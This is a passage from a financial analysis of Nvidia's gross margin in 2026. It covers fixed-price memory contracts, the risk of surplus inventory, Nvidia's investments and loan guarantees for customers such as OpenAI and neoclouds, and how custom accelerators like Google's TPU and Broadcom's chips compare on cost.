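In the earlier memory example, after the price increase, memory accounts for $12.25 of the system's $28.50 cost, and Nvidia charges $103.60. If Nvidia's contract fixes the price of memory at $12.25 and the market price then falls back to $8.75, a rival that buys the same amount of memory at the market price saves $3.50. If the rival lowers its price by that amount, Nvidia has to lower its price to $100.10 to keep the same price difference.

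Nvidia's gross profit is then $71.60, a margin of 71.5%. Without the contract, its cost would have fallen to $25 and its profit would have stayed at $75.10, a margin of 75%. Cheap memory helps Nvidia's margin only to the extent that Nvidia can buy it at the new price. This is one reason the margin may recover more slowly than memory prices fall.

Nvidia's total loss in fiscal 2029, when $88 billion of the July commitments fall due, has a rough upper limit of about $35 billion. Nvidia would overpay by that much if the full $88 billion were for memory at fixed prices and market prices were 40% below the contract price all year. The loss would be large, but only about 6.5% of the gross profit that Nvidia's forecast implies for fiscal 2028.

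The timing may also help Nvidia. At a conference in October, Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis and Bernstein's Rasgon discussed how long the memory shortage could last. According to 李's account in *SemiAnalysis创始人深度解析*, new factories could put prices and margins under pressure after 2028. Nvidia would have taken delivery of most of its July commitments by the end of fiscal 2029, in January 2029. Contracts that run to the end of the decade carry more risk. The same account puts memory makers' gross margins at 88–90%, which leaves them plenty of room to cut prices.

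A fall in memory prices wouldn't normally force Nvidia to write down its inventory. Accounting rules require a write-down when a company expects to recover less from its inventory than it paid, and Nvidia sells its systems for far more than they cost. Having overpaid for memory would instead gradually lower Nvidia's margin as it sold the systems.

A contract price that followed the market would remove most of this loss, but it would also have exposed Nvidia to the price increases of 2026. A price band, with a floor to protect the memory maker and a ceiling to protect Nvidia, would divide the risk between them.

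### If demand falls

Buying too many parts would hurt Nvidia more than overpaying for them. Suppose Nvidia plans to sell 100 systems at $100 each and has ordered parts for all of them at $27.50 per system. If demand falls 30% short, Nvidia uses $1,925 worth of parts and has $825 worth left over. The effect on its margin depends mostly on what it can do with the leftover parts.

| Outcome | Revenue | Gross profit | Gross margin |
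|---|---|---|---|
| Sales as planned | $10,000 | $7,250 | 72.5% |
| 30% fewer sales, all surplus parts postponed | $7,000 | $5,075 | 72.5% |
| 30% fewer sales, half the surplus written off | $7,000 | $4,663 | 66.6% |
| 30% fewer sales, all the surplus written off | $7,000 | $4,250 | 60.7% |
| The same, with prices also down 20% | $5,600 | $2,850 | 50.9% |

At the scale of Nvidia's fiscal 2028 forecast, the surplus would be about $61 billion, compared with the $4.5 billion charge on the H20 in 2025. If Nvidia later found a use for parts it had written off, its margin would look unusually high in that period, because it would already have recorded their cost.

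This example assumes that Nvidia has firm orders for a full year of parts. In July it had committed to $87 billion for fiscal 2028, less than half of the roughly $200 billion in costs implied by its forecast. If the committed parts were the right mix, a 30% shortfall would have left it with no surplus, because it could have ordered less of everything else. The jump to $390 billion has probably used up much of that safety margin.

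A right to postpone deliveries would help most in a temporary slump, although parts can become obsolete before delivery. Nvidia brings out new systems every year, so a right to exchange one generation of memory for the next would be worth almost as much. A cancellation fee would limit the loss. If Nvidia could cancel the surplus for 20% of its price, it would lose $165 instead of $825, and its margin would be just over 70%.

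A right to resell is more useful for some parts than others. The low-power memory beside Nvidia's central processors is similar to the kind in phones, so other companies could use it. HBM has fewer buyers, and most of them would probably also have too much of it in an AI slump. TSMC can give unused production slots to another customer, but once it has printed an Nvidia GPU onto a wafer, only Nvidia can sell the chip.

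Suppliers rarely grant such flexibility without getting something in return, and in mid-2026 the memory makers had little need to offer it. The contracts Nvidia signed then are probably among its least flexible. Nvidia may also hesitate to use the flexibility it has. If SPIL or Kinsus built a production line for Nvidia and Nvidia cancelled its orders, that supplier would have reason to ask for more cash in advance next time, and TSMC would have reason to trust Nvidia's next forecast less.

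## Investments and guarantees that Nvidia gives its customers

Nvidia has ordered parts years ahead, but some of the customers it expects to buy the finished systems can't yet pay for them alone. Banks may not lend a young cloud company or AI lab enough for a data center, even if it has plenty of work. Nvidia helps such customers by buying their shares, guaranteeing their leases or promising to rent their computing. It records the resulting sales at full price, so its 75% margin may overstate what it earns on them.

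### How the aid works

When Nvidia buys a customer's shares, the customer gets cash that it never has to repay. Osmonbekov (2026), in *Nvidia poured $58.1 billion into AI companies' stock in 9 months*, reports that Nvidia bought nearly 12 times as much stock in other companies in the nine months to October 25 as it had a year earlier. It spent almost as much on these purchases as on buying back its own shares. Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic, and *Nvidia gave its first-ever year-ahead forecast* (Gerut, 2026) puts its publicized investments in leading AI labs at nearly $50 billion. It also held about $21 billion of SpaceX shares at the end of June, according to The Next Web's *Nvidia halved its $250bn promise to OpenAI*.

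When Nvidia guarantees a customer's payments, it pays nothing at first but promises the landlord or lender that it will cover part of the loss if the customer stops paying. This makes the landlord or lender more willing to deal with that customer. In late August, Nvidia disclosed that it could owe up to $108.5 billion, nearly all of it from guarantees it signed that month. In October, the maximum was $118 billion, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia's AI Financing Guarantees Hit $118 Billion* (2026). Nvidia had paid nothing under these guarantees by October 25, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Had Made No Guarantee Payments as of Oct. 25* (2026).

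Nvidia's rental agreements help smaller cloud companies, often called neoclouds. Kress said in August that Nvidia promises to pay for a minimum portion of a data center's capacity, which satisfies the banks, and takes a cut of the rental revenue above that minimum. Suppose a data center earns $40 million a year when full, and Nvidia guarantees $24 million. If outside customers rent all of it, Nvidia collects a share of the $16 million above the guarantee. If they rent only $15 million worth, Nvidia pays the missing $9 million. Kress said that Nvidia gets "paid twice", once for the hardware and again through the revenue share, but when rentals fall below the guaranteed minimum, Nvidia in effect returns part of the sale price.

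Nvidia has also signed data center leases of about fifteen years, which it expects to pass on to other companies. It gives some large buyers longer to pay, too. In the July quarter the average wait for payment rose from 45 to 60 days, which Nvidia attributed to terms it gave certain customers with good credit ratings. At 5% interest, waiting another 15 days costs Nvidia only about 0.2% of the price.

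### What the totals include

| Item | Amount ($ billion) | Date | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares bought | 58.1 | Nine months to October 2026 | Stakes in AI labs, infrastructure financiers and other companies |
| Promised share purchases | 25 | July 2026 | The same, subject to conditions |
| Guarantees | 118 at most | October 2026 | Covering losses if customers default |
| Commitments to neoclouds | 32 | October 2026 | Paying for a minimum amount of capacity |
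| Leases for other companies | 20 | July 2026 | Securing data centers for customers |
| Cloud services and leases for Nvidia | 54 | July 2026 | Nvidia's own research and development |

Adding these figures together doesn't give a meaningful total. Nvidia had expected to complete $18 billion of the promised share purchases by January 2027, so the $58.1 billion probably already includes some of them. Nvidia has already spent the money on the shares, while the guarantees show the most it might have to pay over many years. The last row is mainly payment for computing that Nvidia uses itself, rather than aid, though the cloud companies that provide it may spend some of the rent on Nvidia's systems.

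EconoTimes puts Nvidia's cloud agreements and data-center leases at $102 billion in October. In July, Nvidia's cloud services and both kinds of lease came to $74 billion, or $110 billion with the agreements to support neoclouds. The October figure could be a large increase or a small decrease, depending on whether it includes those agreements. If it does, adding the $32 billion would count them twice. Either way, a good part of the $102 billion is for Nvidia's own research. Nvidia's overdue quarterly report, which Kress described on December 1 as nearly complete, should give the breakdown.

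Some widely quoted totals include more than aid to customers. In August, the investor Tomasz Tunguz (2026) put the total at $581 billion, but $279 billion of that is for supplies that Nvidia needs for its own products. The Information's *Nvidia Has Put More Than $170 Billion on the Line for Neoclouds* gives a figure closer to the aid itself, though most of that figure is probably a single guarantee for a site in Ohio where OpenAI is the tenant.

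### Who loses if OpenAI can't pay

The Ohio site is the planned PORTS-Pike campus. SB Energy, a developer owned by the Japanese investment company SoftBank, will build and own the data centers, and OpenAI will rent them for 20 years. According to Rooprai and Bautzer's *Nvidia to provide up to $105 billion guarantee*, Nvidia will invest $1.5 billion in SB Energy. It has also guaranteed the value of the data centers up to a total of $105 billion. In return, the site will host almost only Nvidia's systems.

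*Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI* (Dina, 2026) compares the arrangement to a car lease in which someone promises that the car will still be worth a set amount. Suppose the guaranteed value of one building is $10 billion, and OpenAI becomes insolvent or stops paying rent. SB Energy first has to look for another tenant at the same rent, and if it can't find one, it has to try to sell the building. If it recovers $7 billion, Nvidia pays the other $3 billion, which OpenAI then owes Nvidia.

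That last promise has reassured some observers, but The State of AI questions whether it should. The promise would be valuable if OpenAI abandoned the site while it still had money, and nearly worthless if OpenAI went bankrupt. The value of the buildings would also depend on why OpenAI failed. If it lost its customers to another AI lab, that lab might take over the site, and Nvidia would owe little. If demand for AI fell everywhere, SB Energy would struggle to find another tenant just when OpenAI couldn't repay Nvidia.

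SB Energy would bear any loss beyond the guaranteed amount. The guarantee covers land, power and buildings but not the GPUs, so whoever had financed the GPUs would have to recover the money elsewhere. Nvidia would lose future sales, and its shares in OpenAI and SB Energy would lose value. James Kisner, an analyst at Water Tower Research, told Osmonbekov that in a slump Nvidia would be "double exposed", through its chip sales and investments.

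Nvidia could still make a profit overall if OpenAI failed. It expects each generation of GPUs at the site to bring in $150 billion to $200 billion, which at a 75% margin is $112 billion to $150 billion of gross profit. One full generation would therefore more than cover the $105 billion if OpenAI failed after the GPUs had been paid for. Nvidia would fare worst if OpenAI failed after the buildings were finished but before many GPUs were installed. The guarantee takes effect in phases as buildings become ready, starting in fiscal 2029, and shrinks as OpenAI pays its rent.

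### When aid amounts to a price cut

Suppose Nvidia sells a system for $100 that costs $25 to make, and wins the sale by giving a guarantee that it expects to cost $10 on average. After subtracting the expected cost of the guarantee, Nvidia receives $90 and earns $65, an economic margin of 72%, but it may still report a margin of 75%. If it had given a $10 discount instead, its reported margin would have fallen to 72%.

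American accounting rules require a company to subtract a payment to a customer from its revenue unless it gets something of equal value in return, so a plain rebate would reduce Nvidia's reported revenue. But a guarantee to a customer's landlord, made years before the customer orders any chips, is much harder to match to a sale.

When Nvidia buys shares in a customer, it gives the customer a discount only if it pays more than the shares are worth. If Nvidia pays $10 for shares worth $10, it gets an asset it could resell, and the customer gives up equity equal in value to the cash it receives. If the shares are worth only $6, the other $4 is in effect a discount. The reported margin is 75% in every row of the table.

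| Aid on a $100 sale | Expected cost to Nvidia | Economic margin |
|---|---|---|
| $10 of shares at a fair price | $0 | 75% |
| $10 paid for shares worth $6 | $4 | 74% |
| A guarantee | $10 | 72% |
| A larger guarantee | $20 | 69% |

The fair price of a private company is hard to know. When outside investors pay the same price as Nvidia at the same time, that is good evidence that the price is fair, though they may be counting on Nvidia's continued support. The price is more doubtful when other investors have just turned the company down. Dina (2026), in *Huang: neocloud demand is ‘off the charts’*, relays a report that Nvidia was in talks to back Firmus, a cloud company, after its attempt to sell shares to the public failed. If Nvidia paid close to the price that the public refused, part of its investment would probably be a gift to Firmus.

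On the whole, Nvidia's investments don't look like gifts to its customers so far, since its shareholdings gained about $25 billion in value over the first nine months of fiscal 2027. But only $1.8 billion of that came in the October quarter, when its private holdings lost $1 billion. The earlier gains also depend on the same boom as its chip sales.

If there is a 20% chance that OpenAI defaults, and a default would cost Nvidia half of the maximum under the Ohio guarantee, the expected cost is $10.5 billion, or 6% of the $175 billion in sales from the first generation of GPUs. Deducting that from revenue would reduce a 75% margin on those sales to about 73.4%. Both assumptions are guesses, but they would have to be far worse for this guarantee to account for most of Nvidia's margin. Sales of later generations would spread the cost further.

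Nvidia has good reason to prefer investments and guarantees to a price cut, because it can limit them to customers who need help. A 10% price cut would also go to customers who would have paid the full price. If the customers who need help account for a tenth of sales, and they need help worth 10% of the price, helping only them costs Nvidia 1% of sales instead of 10%.

### Whether Nvidia is creating its own demand

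Critics call these deals circular financing, because Nvidia provides money to companies that then buy its chips. *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower* (Hong, 2026) describes concern that they create artificial demand. An earlier plan fit the description of circular financing even better. In September 2025, Nvidia and OpenAI announced that Nvidia would invest up to $100 billion as part of an agreement covering at least 10 gigawatts of data centers. *Nvidia CFO admits the $100 billion OpenAI megadeal ‘still’ isn’t signed* (Roytburg, 2025) reports that the deal was still unsigned that December. The Next Web reports that it stalled after some people inside Nvidia expressed doubts.

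Huang defends the investments partly by pointing to Anthropic, which he has said he regrets not funding early. Google and Amazon did fund it, and Anthropic runs many of its models on their chips. Huang also wants customers beyond the hyperscalers, and he said on a call in August that such customers were doubling their purchases every year. Kress acknowledged on the same call that some would call the aid circular financing, but said the AI labs' growth was "limited by compute" and not by demand. She added that outside lenders judge every neocloud deal for themselves, and that other customers could use the systems if a partner's plans changed. The lenders' judgment is weaker evidence than it would otherwise be, because they take Nvidia's promise of a minimum payment into account.

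Nvidia's sales are too large for the aid to explain most of them. Its revenue in the twelve months to October 2026 was about $362 billion. The $58.1 billion it spent on customers' shares equals a fifth of its revenue over the same nine months, and not all of that money returns to Nvidia, because AI labs also pay staff and buy computing that runs on other chips. Even if those shares were all worthless and the whole sum were counted as a discount, Nvidia's economic margin for the period would be about 69% instead of 75%. Its guarantees total at most $118 billion, a third of a year's revenue, but $105 billion of that is for the Ohio site, which has contributed little or nothing to sales so far. The neocloud agreements in force in July would cost Nvidia at most $8 billion in any one of the next few years.

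Comparing Nvidia's financial support for customers with its revenue can understate how much that support raises demand, though. A neocloud that receives $10 million from Nvidia may be able to borrow another $40 million and spend all $50 million on a data center. Nvidia is also working with Apollo, BlackRock and other investment firms to raise more than $500 billion from outside investors for AI infrastructure. Those investors are risking their own money, but some might not invest without Nvidia's involvement.

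The chip shortage limits how much these investments and guarantees affect Nvidia's sales today. If we set Nvidia's fiscal 2027 sales at 100, its customers' plans in August implied demand of 200 for the following year, but supply allowed sales of only 170. Kress expected the AI labs to account for about a quarter of those sales, or roughly 42. The labs could cut their purchases by 30, or about 70%, and Nvidia would still sell everything it could make, as long as the other customers' plans were genuine and didn't depend on the labs.

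Nvidia has little reason to subsidize a weak buyer when a strong one is waiting, because it would give up a sure $100 sale for a risky one of the same size. Its aid during the shortage is easier to explain as a way to gain independent customers and exclusive sites for later years.

Once chip supply catches up, Nvidia will have more reason to finance risky buyers. Suppose a system that costs $25 to make would otherwise go unsold. If Nvidia finances a buyer who has a 50% chance of paying the $100 price, it collects $50 on average, twice what the system cost. A bank that lent the same buyer $100 would expect to lose half of it. Nvidia's high margin therefore lets it take risks that no bank would. Rivals can also push Nvidia to offer buyers more, as AMD has by giving some large customers the right to buy its shares cheaply. Nvidia might then keep its prices and reported margin steady for years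 while giving away more on each sale through investments and guarantees.

The annual cost of insuring Nvidia's debt rose from 0.40% to 0.82% of the amount insured after reports in July that Nvidia might guarantee $250 billion for OpenAI, according to a note by Bill Birmingham of Rex Financial that Gerut quotes. That cost is still low, so investors thought it unlikely that Nvidia would default. But Nvidia could lose a great deal on its guarantees without defaulting, and its shareholders would bear the loss.

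## Custom chips and whether they avoid Nvidia's margin

Nvidia's largest customers can also pay less by designing their own accelerators and hiring a partner to help turn the designs into chips. Google has done this for about ten years with its tensor processing unit (TPU), and Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and OpenAI now have their own chips. A buyer that moves work to such a chip avoids Nvidia's margin on that work but pays the partner's margin, which is also high.

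### Who designs what

The buyer decides what the chip should do, chooses the number of calculating units and the amount of memory, describes the logic in code, and writes the software. The partner turns that description into a physical layout that TSMC can manufacture, and adds circuits that few buyers could design themselves. On Broadcom's September 2026 earnings call, transcribed in Statementdog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿*, chief executive Hock Tan said Broadcom's contributions to Google's TPU include high-speed data links, connections between chips, memory integration and packaging. Broadcom also arranges the supply of wafers, substrates and HBM, and sells Google the finished chip.

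Other buyers divide the work differently. Amazon's chip unit, Annapurna Labs, designs much of its Trainium accelerator itself and uses Marvell and the Taiwanese firm Alchip for parts of the job. For Google's eighth-generation TPUs, Broadcom works on the 8i, which is mainly for inference, and Taiwan's MediaTek works on the 8t, which is mainly for training. A buyer that does more itself pays its partner less, but it needs more engineers and bears more of the risk that the chip won't work.

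Partners typically charge an engineering fee during development and then a price per chip. None of them publishes its margin on custom accelerators. Marvell's company-wide gross margin was just under 60% in late 2025, excluding some accounting costs. MediaTek's was below 50%, though it mostly sells phone chips.

### What a TPU gives up

Most of the work in running an AI model is matrix multiplication, multiplying rows and columns of numbers and adding up the results. A TPU does this in a systolic array, a grid of small units that each multiply two numbers and add the product to a running total. The chip first loads a block of the model's parameters into the grid, one per unit. Inputs then enter from one side and move across one unit per clock tick, while the running totals move down. The first TPU had a grid of 256 by 256 units, so it could use each input 256 times after fetching it from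 memory once.

A GPU consists of many small processors that can follow different instructions. Its schedulers, which decide which calculations run next, take up space that a TPU can use for arithmetic. But a GPU is better at running programs that branch or fetch data from scattered places. The two designs have become more similar, because Nvidia has built matrix units into its data-center GPUs since 2017 and TPUs have more flexible processors beside the grid.

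Small matrices waste space on a large grid, since a 128-by-128 block of parameters fills only a quarter of a 256-by-256 grid. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis told Sequoia that the Chinese company DeepSeek shaped its model's experts, the specialized parts that handle different tokens, to suit Nvidia's Hopper chips. He said that TPUs struggle to run the model. He also said that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models favor different hardware because OpenAI's use a smaller fraction of their parameters for each token.

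Huang defends the GPU on the grounds that nobody knows what the next model will look like. He told Patel that researchers who invent a new attention mechanism, or combine two kinds of model, need a chip they can program freely, and that new algorithms bring much larger gains than better silicon. That is a good reason for a cloud company to buy GPUs, because it has to run whatever its customers bring, but a weaker one for an AI lab that can design its models and chips together. Patel pointed out that Claude and Gemini, arguably two of the world's top three models, were trained on TPUs.

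### How good a custom chip has to be

Patel said a rival chip need only be "not more than 70% worse" than Nvidia's, but he did not account for the chip partner's profit or the cost of the site. Huang replied that custom-chip suppliers earn 65% margins and asked, "What are you really saving?"

Suppose Nvidia sells a system for 100 at Patel's 70% margin, so it costs 30 to make, and a custom system also costs 30 to make. The building, power and staff add 50 per system whichever chip the buyer chooses, bringing the Nvidia system's total cost to 150. The custom system's price is 30 ÷ (1 − partner's margin), and its total cost is that price plus 50. To match Nvidia's cost per unit of work, the custom system has to do a share of the Nvidia system's work equal to its own total cost divided by 150.

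| Partner's margin | Price of custom system | Total cost | Performance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65% | 85.7 | 135.7 | 90% |
| 50% | 60 | 110 | 73% |
| None | 30 | 80 | 53% |

On these numbers, Huang is mostly right. A buyer whose partner earns a 65% margin saves 14% on the system and less than 10% overall, so the saving disappears if the custom chip is only slightly worse than Nvidia's.

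However, his answer depends heavily on rounding Nvidia's margin down to 70%. At Nvidia's actual margin of 75%, the system costs 25 to make. A partner with a 65% margin would charge 71.4 for it, and the buyer would break even at 81% of Nvidia's performance. For the same manufacturing cost, a seller with a 75% margin charges 40% more than one with a 65% margin.

### What Broadcom earns, and on which parts

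Broadcom's chief financial officer, Amie Thuener, first gave the gross margin of its chip business as 76% on the September call, then corrected it to 67%. The corrected figure matches the company's accounts. Broadcom (2026) reported gross profit of $22.2 billion for the quarter to August 2, excluding some accounting costs. Its software business, with a margin of 94%, earned about $8.2 billion of that. The other $14.0 billion came from $20.8 billion of chip sales, a gross margin of 67%.

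That figure covers all of Broadcom's chips, including those for broadband and phones. The forecast for the next quarter gives a better idea of the margin on AI chips, because they account for nearly all of the expected growth. It implies that chip sales will rise by about $5.3 billion and gross profit on them by about $3.3 billion, or 62% of the extra sales. Rounding in the forecast could move that percentage by a few points. In the previous quarter, AI revenue rose to $16.7 billion from the $10.8 billion given in MarketBeat's *Broadcom Q2 2026 Earnings Call Transcript*. Gross profit on the extra chip sales that quarter was also about 62%, if software margins were steady.

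Even that probably overstates the margin on accelerators, since 27% of Broadcom's AI revenue comes from networking. If the networking products have a 75% margin, the accelerators have a margin of about 57%. Thuener said accelerators and the growing amount of memory in them were pulling down the company's gross margin. Tan told analysts to look instead at the operating margin, which was 61% for the chip business. Broadcom spends only 6% of chip revenue on research and other operating expenses, partly because its customers do much of the design.

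Huang's 65% is therefore somewhat high, but the bigger problem is that he treats Broadcom's margin as if it applied to the whole system. Nvidia sells nearly everything in the rack and earns its margin on all of it, while Broadcom earns its margin only on what it supplies. For example, Tan said customers have to secure the ordinary server memory themselves. They can also buy processors, boards and cooling directly, for roughly what Nvidia would pay.

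Suppose that Broadcom supplies 20 of the 30 in manufacturing costs at a 57% margin, and the buyer gets the rest for 11, including an assembler's markup. The custom system then costs 57.5, and the buyer breaks even at 72% of Nvidia's performance instead of 90%. With Huang's 65% margin on Broadcom's part, the break-even point is 79%. The two-thirds share is a guess, and some customers buy whole racks from Broadcom, which would push the break-even point back up.

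A company that uses someone else's custom chip may pay two markups. Broadcom delivers TPUs to Anthropic as well as Google, but Google owns the design and presumably charges for it. If Google added 20% to the price of the system in the last example, it would take some of the margin Anthropic avoids paying Nvidia, and the system would need 79% of Nvidia's performance for Anthropic to break even.

Tan claims a much larger saving than Huang allows. He said on the call that customers can run their models on a custom chip at half the cost of a GPU, and later "less than half". Bernstein's Stacy Rasgon had calculated from Broadcom's forecasts that its revenue would be $11 billion to $12 billion per gigawatt, against about $40 billion for Nvidia. Tan told him, "you made my point exactly". But Tan later put Broadcom's revenue at $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt, which is only 25% to 50% less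 than Nvidia's.

If Broadcom and Nvidia are selling the same thing, a Broadcom price of half Nvidia's is hard to reconcile with Broadcom's margin. If an Nvidia system sells for 100 and costs 25 to make, Broadcom's product would sell for 50 and, at a margin of about 60%, cost 20 to make. A simpler chip might cost that much less, but more likely, part of the price gap comes from equipment that Nvidia includes in its price and Broadcom's customers buy elsewhere.

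There is little independent evidence on performance. Tan said that the TPU 8i matches or beats Nvidia's Vera Rubin, and that OpenAI's first chip, Jalapeño, beats the older Grace Blackwell at inference. These are a supplier's claims about its own products, and OpenAI designed Jalapeño around its own models. Huang doubts Amazon's claim of a 40% cost advantage for Trainium. Dylan Patel has since told Sequoia that Google and Amazon are working with him to add their chips to SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, which should make the comparison much easier.

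### How many chips it takes to recover the design cost

The break-even figures leave out the cost of designing the chip, which the buyer pays whether it makes a thousand or a million. Suppose a generation costs $1 billion, including software and the partner's engineering fees, and that each unit in the example is worth $1,000, so an Nvidia system costs $100,000 per accelerator. With the custom system at $57,500, the volumes are:

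| Performance compared with Nvidia | Saving per custom chip | Chips needed to recover $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | $27,500 | 36,000 |
| 80% | $12,500 | 80,000 |
| 75% | $5,000 | 200,000 |
| 72% or less | None | Never |

Google has no trouble reaching these volumes. The analyst Ming-Chi Kuo reported in November 2026 that Google had cut its planned 2027 shipments of the TPU 8i by about one million, or roughly 20% (TMTPost, *郭明錤：谷歌预计将调整TPU 8t与8i系列2027年出货比重*). The original plan was therefore near five million chips, which would bring the cost of a $1 billion design to $200 per chip. A company that needs only 50,000 chips would pay $20,000 per chip for the same design, so custom chips are an option for only a few very large buyers. Broadcom, for example, has six customers for its custom chips.

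Those customers also risk paying for a chip they can't use. Huang told Patel to "look at the number of ASICs that have been canceled" but didn't name any. Reuters reported that Meta dropped an early inference chip after a disappointing small-scale test and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia GPUs in 2022. The Information reported in June 2025 that Microsoft's next accelerator would be at least six months late. A delay makes a custom chip less competitive because Nvidia releases a new system every year. If a chip with 90% of the current system's performance is delayed until Nvidia releases one that does twice as much work for the same total cost, it will have only 45% of the new system's performance, which is below every break-even point in the tables.

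### What buyers have ordered

Google has used TPUs in its own data centers since 2015 and rents them to cloud customers, and it now supplies outsiders on a much larger scale. In October 2025 Anthropic agreed to use up to one million TPUs, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due in 2026, and in April 2026 it announced a further multi-gigawatt agreement with Google and Broadcom. Most of the table below comes from Tan's September forecasts. Broadcom's financial years end around the start of November.

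| Chip | User | Size and timing |
|---|---|---|
| TPU | Anthropic | 1 gigawatt in 2026, 5 in 2027 and another 10 in 2028 |
| TPU | Google | Tens of billions of dollars' worth a year from Broadcom, for several years |
| Jalapeño and its successor | OpenAI | 1.3 gigawatts in 2027, more than 5 in 2028 |
| MTIA | Meta | 3 gigawatts through 2028, over three generations |
| Trainium2 | Anthropic, through Amazon | Nearly 500,000 chips by October 2025, with a million planned by the end of that year |
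| Trainium | OpenAI, through Amazon | About 2 gigawatts, agreed in February 2026 |
| Maia 200 | Microsoft | In use since January 2026, volume undisclosed |

Custom chips still bring in far less money than Nvidia's. Broadcom's accelerators brought in about $12.2 billion in the quarter to August, which was 73% of its AI revenue and an eighth of Nvidia's total revenue in nearly the same period. Custom chips have a larger share of shipments. The research firm TrendForce forecast in January 2026 that they would be in almost 28% of the AI servers shipped that year.

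Broadcom expects AI revenue of about $58 billion in fiscal 2026, $115 billion in fiscal 2027 and $230 billion in fiscal 2028. CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) quotes CEO Hock Tan as having "a pretty high degree of confidence" that the company will ship the roughly $350 billion planned for fiscal 2027 and 2028. Broadcom's AI revenue would roughly double in fiscal 2027, somewhat faster than the 75% growth Nvidia forecasts for about the same period, so it would rise only from about 14% of Nvidia's total revenue to 16%.

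Custom chips look more important when measured by power than by revenue. Rasgon added up the plans of Broadcom's customers and got about 10 gigawatts for 2027, compared with the 17 gigawatts implied by Nvidia's forecast. If customers installed all of it, Broadcom's chips would make up over a third of the two companies' combined capacity but only about 14% of their combined data-center revenue. But customers may not install it all in time. Tan said some data centers won't be ready, and $115 billion would buy only 4 to 6 gigawatts at $20 billion to $30 billion per gigawatt.

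### Whether Anthropic is the exception

When Patel asked Huang in April why Anthropic was moving to TPUs if Nvidia's systems were cheaper to run, Huang answered that "Anthropic is a unique instance, not a trend". He said that neither TPUs nor Trainium would be growing without Anthropic, and he attributed Anthropic's choice to the early funding it got from Google and Amazon.

Friedman, in *Jensen Huang on Anthropic, OpenAI, China, and demand for inference tokens*, largely agrees. He argues that AI labs choose chips as part of a package that includes investment, rather than by comparing total cost of ownership. If he is right, forecasts that AI labs will leave Nvidia for custom chips leave out the financing behind the only important case so far.

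Anthropic does account for much of the growth. It plans 5 gigawatts in 2027 and 10 in 2028, about half of what Broadcom's customers plan in each year, and Tan expects it to become Broadcom's largest accelerator customer in 2027. But other customers make up the rest. Google has signed a long-term agreement for future TPUs, Meta has three generations of chips on the way, and OpenAI began receiving Jalapeño chips in the quarter to August. OpenAI is also developing the next two generations with Broadcom, and its plans for more than 5 gigawatts in 2028 would make it Broadcom's second-largest accelerator customer. Some of this was already known in April. OpenAI had announced its chip program with Broadcom the previous October, and when Patel brought it up, Huang replied that OpenAI was still "vastly Nvidia".

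OpenAI's choices also count against the financing explanation. According to figures Patel cited, Nvidia had invested up to $30 billion in OpenAI and $10 billion in Anthropic, yet both companies kept ordering custom chips. If investment determined which chips they bought, they should have moved toward Nvidia. Google and Meta can pay for their own data centers and don't need a supplier's money.

Financing still matters, because Broadcom now offers it too. In June 2026 it set up a program with the investment firms Apollo and Blackstone to fund more than 20 gigawatts for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2028. The first $35 billion pays for one gigawatt for Anthropic. An analyst on the September call put Broadcom's maximum exposure on that deal at about $29 billion, and Thuener confirmed the figure. Broadcom says it guarantees part of the equipment's future value only where necessary and considers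 the risk low. If it had a 10% chance of losing a third of the maximum, the expected loss would be about $1 billion, or 3% to 5% of what Tan says Broadcom sells per gigawatt. Broadcom's true margin on such deals, like Nvidia's, is lower than the one it reports.

The contracts contradict Huang's claim that there is "only one Anthropic", but most of the planned capacity still depends on two labs that need outside funding. Bank of America's Vivek Arya asked Tan how much choice those labs have, since they often rely on cloud companies, some linked to Nvidia, for buildings and power. Tan conceded that this was true in the short term but said both labs would eventually run their own data centers. If either lab runs short of money before then, Broadcom's 2028 forecast will suffer more than Nvidia's, because Nvidia has many more customers.

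### Custom chips as a bargaining tool

A custom chip can save its owner money even if it is little used, because it can push Nvidia to lower its price. In the earlier example, a custom system with 80% of Nvidia's performance has a total cost of 107.5, or 134.4 for the same amount of work as one Nvidia system. Nvidia would have to cut its system price from 100 to 84.4 to match that total cost. Without replacing any GPUs with its own chips, a company that spends $20 billion a year on Nvidia systems would then save $3.1 billion a year, three times the assumed cost of designing the chip.

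Hyperscalers made up 56% of Nvidia's data-center revenue in the October quarter. If they made up the same share of sales in the example and all got that discount, the average price would drop to 91.3 and Nvidia's gross margin would fall from 70% to about 67%. The loss is modest because the other customers would still pay full price. It would be larger if the hyperscalers passed on their savings and forced the smaller clouds that compete with them to ask for discounts too.

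The threat to use a custom chip works only if Nvidia believes it and would lose sales by ignoring it. For the threat to be believable, the chip has to run the buyer's models well, and the buyer needs enough wafers and memory to make more of them. During the shortage, Nvidia can sell any system that a hyperscaler turns down to the next company in the queue for the full 100, so it has little reason to offer 84.4. Even the best custom chip may therefore have little effect on Nvidia's prices until supply catches up.

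Nvidia's accounts fit that prediction. Its gross margin has stayed near 75% while custom chips have spread, and Nvidia attributes its expected decline to memory prices. Individual customers might still have received discounts that were too small to show up in the average or that took another form. SemiAnalysis estimated in November 2025 that competition from TPUs had already saved OpenAI about 30% on its Nvidia systems, before OpenAI had used any TPUs. Much of that supposed saving came from Nvidia's investment in OpenAI, which is a discount only if Nvidia overpaid for its shares.

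Huang's regret over not funding Anthropic is better evidence that custom chips affect what Nvidia offers. He told Patel, "I'm not going to make that same mistake again." Nvidia's investments in AI labs suggest that it is responding to the competition by funding labs rather than cutting its list prices. These investments don't reduce its reported margin.

Buyers are bargaining more openly with the companies that help them make custom chips. Broadcom acknowledged in June 2026 that it wouldn't get all of Google's TPU orders, according to DIGITIMES's *Google TPU訂單大搬風 聯發科、Marvell、博通三分天下* (2026), whose headline divides the orders among MediaTek, Marvell and Broadcom. TechNews' *博通坦言 TPU 丟單，客戶 Google 朝供應商多元化發展* (2026) relays a note from the bank Macquarie that describes Google as deliberately diversifying its suppliers. *Google's TPU v10 turns multi-vendor, deepening MediaTek's ASIC role* (Liu,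 2026) reports that by August the tenth-generation TPU also had several design partners, with a larger role for MediaTek. The Information had reported in March 2025 that MediaTek charged Google less per chip than Broadcom did.

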